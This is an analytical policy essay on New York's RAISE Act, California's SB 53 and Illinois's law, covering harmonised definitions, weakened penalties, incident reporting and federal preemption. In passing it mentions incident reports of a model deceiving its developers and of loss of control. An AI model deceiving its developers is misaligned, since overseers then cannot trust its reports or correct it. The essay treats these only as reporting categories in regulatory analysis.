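The New York State Senate amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation by a developer with $500 million in revenue from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%. It also removed a duty to implement safeguards against unreasonable risk and the attorney general's express power under the act to seek an injunction. Finally, it dropped the original bill's requirement that developers record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

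The rewrite also made the law stronger. Halving the casualty threshold made the law cover more potential accidents. The original bill put all its duties on large developers, while the final law also requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the framework that replaced the original safety protocol is more prescriptive about governance and mitigation.

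The sponsors won further additions in the final negotiations. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from Gounardes's office, lists a dedicated oversight office, the 72-hour deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations and a requirement to describe safety plans in detail. New York could add all of these while keeping California's definitions.

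The San Francisco Public Press argues that the amendment eliminated the law's preventive power, because companies would report only after people had been hurt or property damaged. That is mostly true for stolen weights and loss of control. But developers must still report some cases in which a model deceives them, even if nobody has been harmed, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use.

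### How much of the loss came from harmonisation

New York lost the $100 million test and the requirement to report thefts that injure nobody as a direct result of harmonising its definitions with California's. Both were in definitions that had differed between the two states.

Adopting California's definitions does not explain why New York dropped its deployment ban. New York could have adopted every California definition and added one sentence forbidding large frontier developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable catastrophic risk. That ban might have been broader than the original, because California's definition has no strict causation tests, but legislators could have put those tests in the ban itself.

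Shared definitions also did not require lower penalties. A law with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a casualty threshold of 50 can still carry a $10 million fine. The final law's maximum penalty for repeat violations is higher than California's, so Hochul did not insist on identical penalties.

If Hochul's office wanted to copy California's whole law, rather than only its definitions, that would explain more of the losses. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that her office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors could not change its mind. But Hochul accepted a shorter reporting deadline and a new office that California lacks, so she was evidently willing to negotiate on uniformity.

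Hochul also wanted to change the bill because it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as she wrote in her approval message (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This is a plausible reason to drop a ban that depended on the word "unreasonable". It does not explain the cut in penalties or the replacement of the $100 million spending test with a revenue test, since the two tests are about equally specific.

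Industry groups tried to influence the result. Axios reported that lobbyists negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that uniform state laws would give companies certainty. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. A political group backed by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

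The evidence does not show that donations decided the matter. Supporters of the bill held their own fundraiser for Hochul, which raised about $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions". Lapowsky's sources, who were anonymous and disliked Hochul's proposal, said that it went further than Tech:NYC had asked and that the group preferred some of the original wording to California's. Their account still makes it harder to believe that Hochul simply relayed the group's demands.

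Harmonisation is also hard to separate from industry pressure, because companies had already influenced the text that New York copied. California's SB 53 lost its audits and its $10 million maximum penalty in bargaining while it was still a bill, and Hochul brought the results into New York by starting from that text.

The ban was most likely dropped and the penalties lowered because Hochul wanted a lighter law, industry encouraged this, and California supplied a ready-made text. No public record shows how much weight Hochul gave to each reason. Harmonising definitions alone would have left the ban and the large penalties in place.

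The premise that a state can match definitions without weakening its law is therefore true, but New York shows that legislators cannot take this for granted. Illinois kept the shared definitions and added an audit requirement, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. A legislature can protect itself by copying the definitions section into its bill and voting on penalties and bans separately.

Another drawback of copying both definitions and duties is that the second state adds much less protection than the first did. Large developers already had to follow California's rules, so Lapowsky observes that repeating them in New York would mainly give a second attorney general the power to punish violations. One source saw little difference between signing that version and vetoing it. That view undervalues a second enforcer, which could act if California's officials did not, or if a court struck down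 SB 53.

### Experiments with definitions or with duties

The best-known argument for letting states differ is that they can try different policies and learn from the results, which is why CSIS describes them as laboratories. So far, though, most of these experiments have tested which bills can pass. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Newsom vetoed it, so nobody learned whether the requirement would make models safer.

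Officials can learn more from laws in force, and shared definitions can make the lessons clearer. From January 2027, a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York but 15 days in California. Officials could compare the early and late reports of the same event to see whether the extra time produced better information. If the states also defined incidents differently, officials would find it harder to tell whether one report came later because of the longer deadline or because the event met that state's definition later.

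Even then, comparisons between states have limits. The same few companies have the main duties in all three states, and a developer that fixes a problem found by its Illinois auditor will probably fix it for customers everywhere. Researchers could compare the company's safety record before and after the audits began, but they could not use California as an unaffected comparison group.

Governments cannot find out whether a definition is too narrow by experimenting only with the duties attached to it. At least one government has to collect reports of thefts that injure nobody to learn how many useful warnings the injury condition prevents. Someone also has to require or encourage reports about models below 10^26 operations to learn whether those models cause serious incidents.

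A state that lowered its compute threshold would learn slowly from the change because there are so few models to study. Suppose it covered 15 more models and none had a serious incident in the first year. Even if the true chance were 18% per model, the probability of seeing no incidents would be about 5%, since 0.82^15 ≈ 0.05. Officials would therefore learn little about rare disasters from a year without incidents. Reports of smaller, more frequent failures would be more informative.

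A state can test a wider definition without abandoning the shared one. For example, it could keep California's four types of critical safety incident and separately require reports of any theft of model weights. Its count of critical safety incidents would stay comparable with other states', and officials would learn how many thefts the shared definition had missed.

The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI backed four California bills in September 2026, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules. A company can therefore want common definitions and still accept that one state will try new requirements before the others.

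### One mistake in every state

If every state copies the same threshold, any mistake in it will apply in every state. Suppose three legislatures each choose a compute threshold. Each has a 20% chance of setting it so high that it misses a dangerous model, and a 20% chance of setting it so low that it covers many harmless ones.

| Result | All copy one choice | All choose independently |
|---|---|---|
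| Every state misses the dangerous model | 20% | 0.8% |
| At least one state covers many harmless models | 20% | 49% |

The 0.8% is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, and the 49% is 1 − 0.8^3. When states choose definitions independently, a complete miss is much less likely, but an overly broad rule in at least one state is much more likely. Coverage in one state can be enough to make a developer assess a model it sells nationwide. Independent choices are attractive when the duties are mostly disclosure, because unnecessary coverage then does little harm. They would be less attractive if each state banned or licensed models above its threshold.

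Real legislatures do not choose independently, so the benefit of letting them differ would be smaller than in this example. CSIS found that many of the same companies, experts and advocacy groups influenced the American and European rules. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the report that Newsom commissioned and vice-chair of another working group on the Code. Three states advised by the same people could easily make the same mistake, even if they worded their definitions differently.

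Copying can also make a mistake harder to correct. CSIS suggests that the final SB 53 may have created a "lock-in effect", after which RAISE and a Massachusetts bill moved quickly in the same direction. The first state to fix a shared error then has an unusual definition, which companies can criticise for adding to the patchwork of state laws. New York dropped its original provision on stolen weights in this way.

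Supporters of common definitions can reply that states are free to update them together. Bommasani and colleagues recommend including ways to change a threshold or replace the measure behind it. The states already plan regular reviews, but on different schedules and through different agencies. They could publish joint recommendations, so the first state to act on them would not have to defend the change alone.

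### Waiting for Congress

If the three states had waited for a federal definition after the federal executive order of October 2023, they would still be waiting more than three years later, without an enforceable standard of their own. A legislature might prefer to wait anyway, because anything it passes now could soon be out of date.

Sponsors from all three states wrote to frontier developers in September 2026. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), including Senator Scott Wiener of California and two Illinois legislators, urged the companies to establish a safety framework immediately because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They added that the framework would not replace state, federal or international action. Their reasoning counts against relying only on government, and even more strongly against waiting for Congress.

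Waiting would do less harm in a fourth state than it would have done in California, because the largest developers already have duties under other states' laws, and their frameworks cover risks to people in every state. A year's delay might make little difference if the fourth state planned only to copy those duties, but it would leave a gap if the state wanted to cover something the other laws miss, such as thefts that injure nobody.

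Copying the shared text now is a reasonable compromise for a state that wants its own enforcement powers. If Congress later adopts similar definitions, the state will have little to change, and if it adopts very different ones, the state can amend its law or defend the difference.

### Common definitions or a federal ceiling

Some people who complain about a patchwork of state laws want states to use the same text, while others want Congress to stop states from going further. The table separates the two positions.

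| Who | Common definitions | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Through a national standard | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Has asked for one |
| Anthropic | Yes | Partly, in its October 2026 draft |
| Tech:NYC | Yes | Took no position in its statement on RAISE |
| Bores and Gounardes | As a minimum | No |

The White House has been the most consistent in seeking a federal ceiling on state rules. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended limiting AI funding for states whose regulations might make the money less effective. According to CSIS, the administration's March 2026 recommendations are meant to create a light national framework that would displace existing and future state rules.

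OpenAI has asked for federal preemption in the past, but its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls on states to continue "aligning on the core elements", as California, New York and Illinois have done. The company presents this alignment as a route to a national and international standard and warns against "chaos at the state level".

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and offered lawmakers a transparency framework that it said could apply at the state, federal or international level. Its 2026 draft bill shows that it supported a common framework without wanting to keep every state rule.

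The trade groups do not all agree either. After Hochul signed RAISE, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the act's similarity to California's law as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" in the absence of federal action. CCIA has promoted the economic benefits of federal preemption while objecting to the substance of both states' laws.

The sponsors of RAISE treat shared rules as a minimum. After the negotiations, Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). He and Gounardes joined other state lawmakers in urging Congress not to block state regulation. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, accepted a larger federal role in incident reporting, where his law lets developers use an equivalent federal system.

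Safety and civil-liberties groups mostly support shared rules that states can exceed. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the California and New York laws "the starting point, not the finish line", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Several safety groups praised the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act even though it would have preempted some state laws. Trahan's *What They're Saying* collects their statements. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called it the strongest federal proposal to date. The institute was willing to accept some preemption, but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, so that developers would always be subject to enforceable rules.
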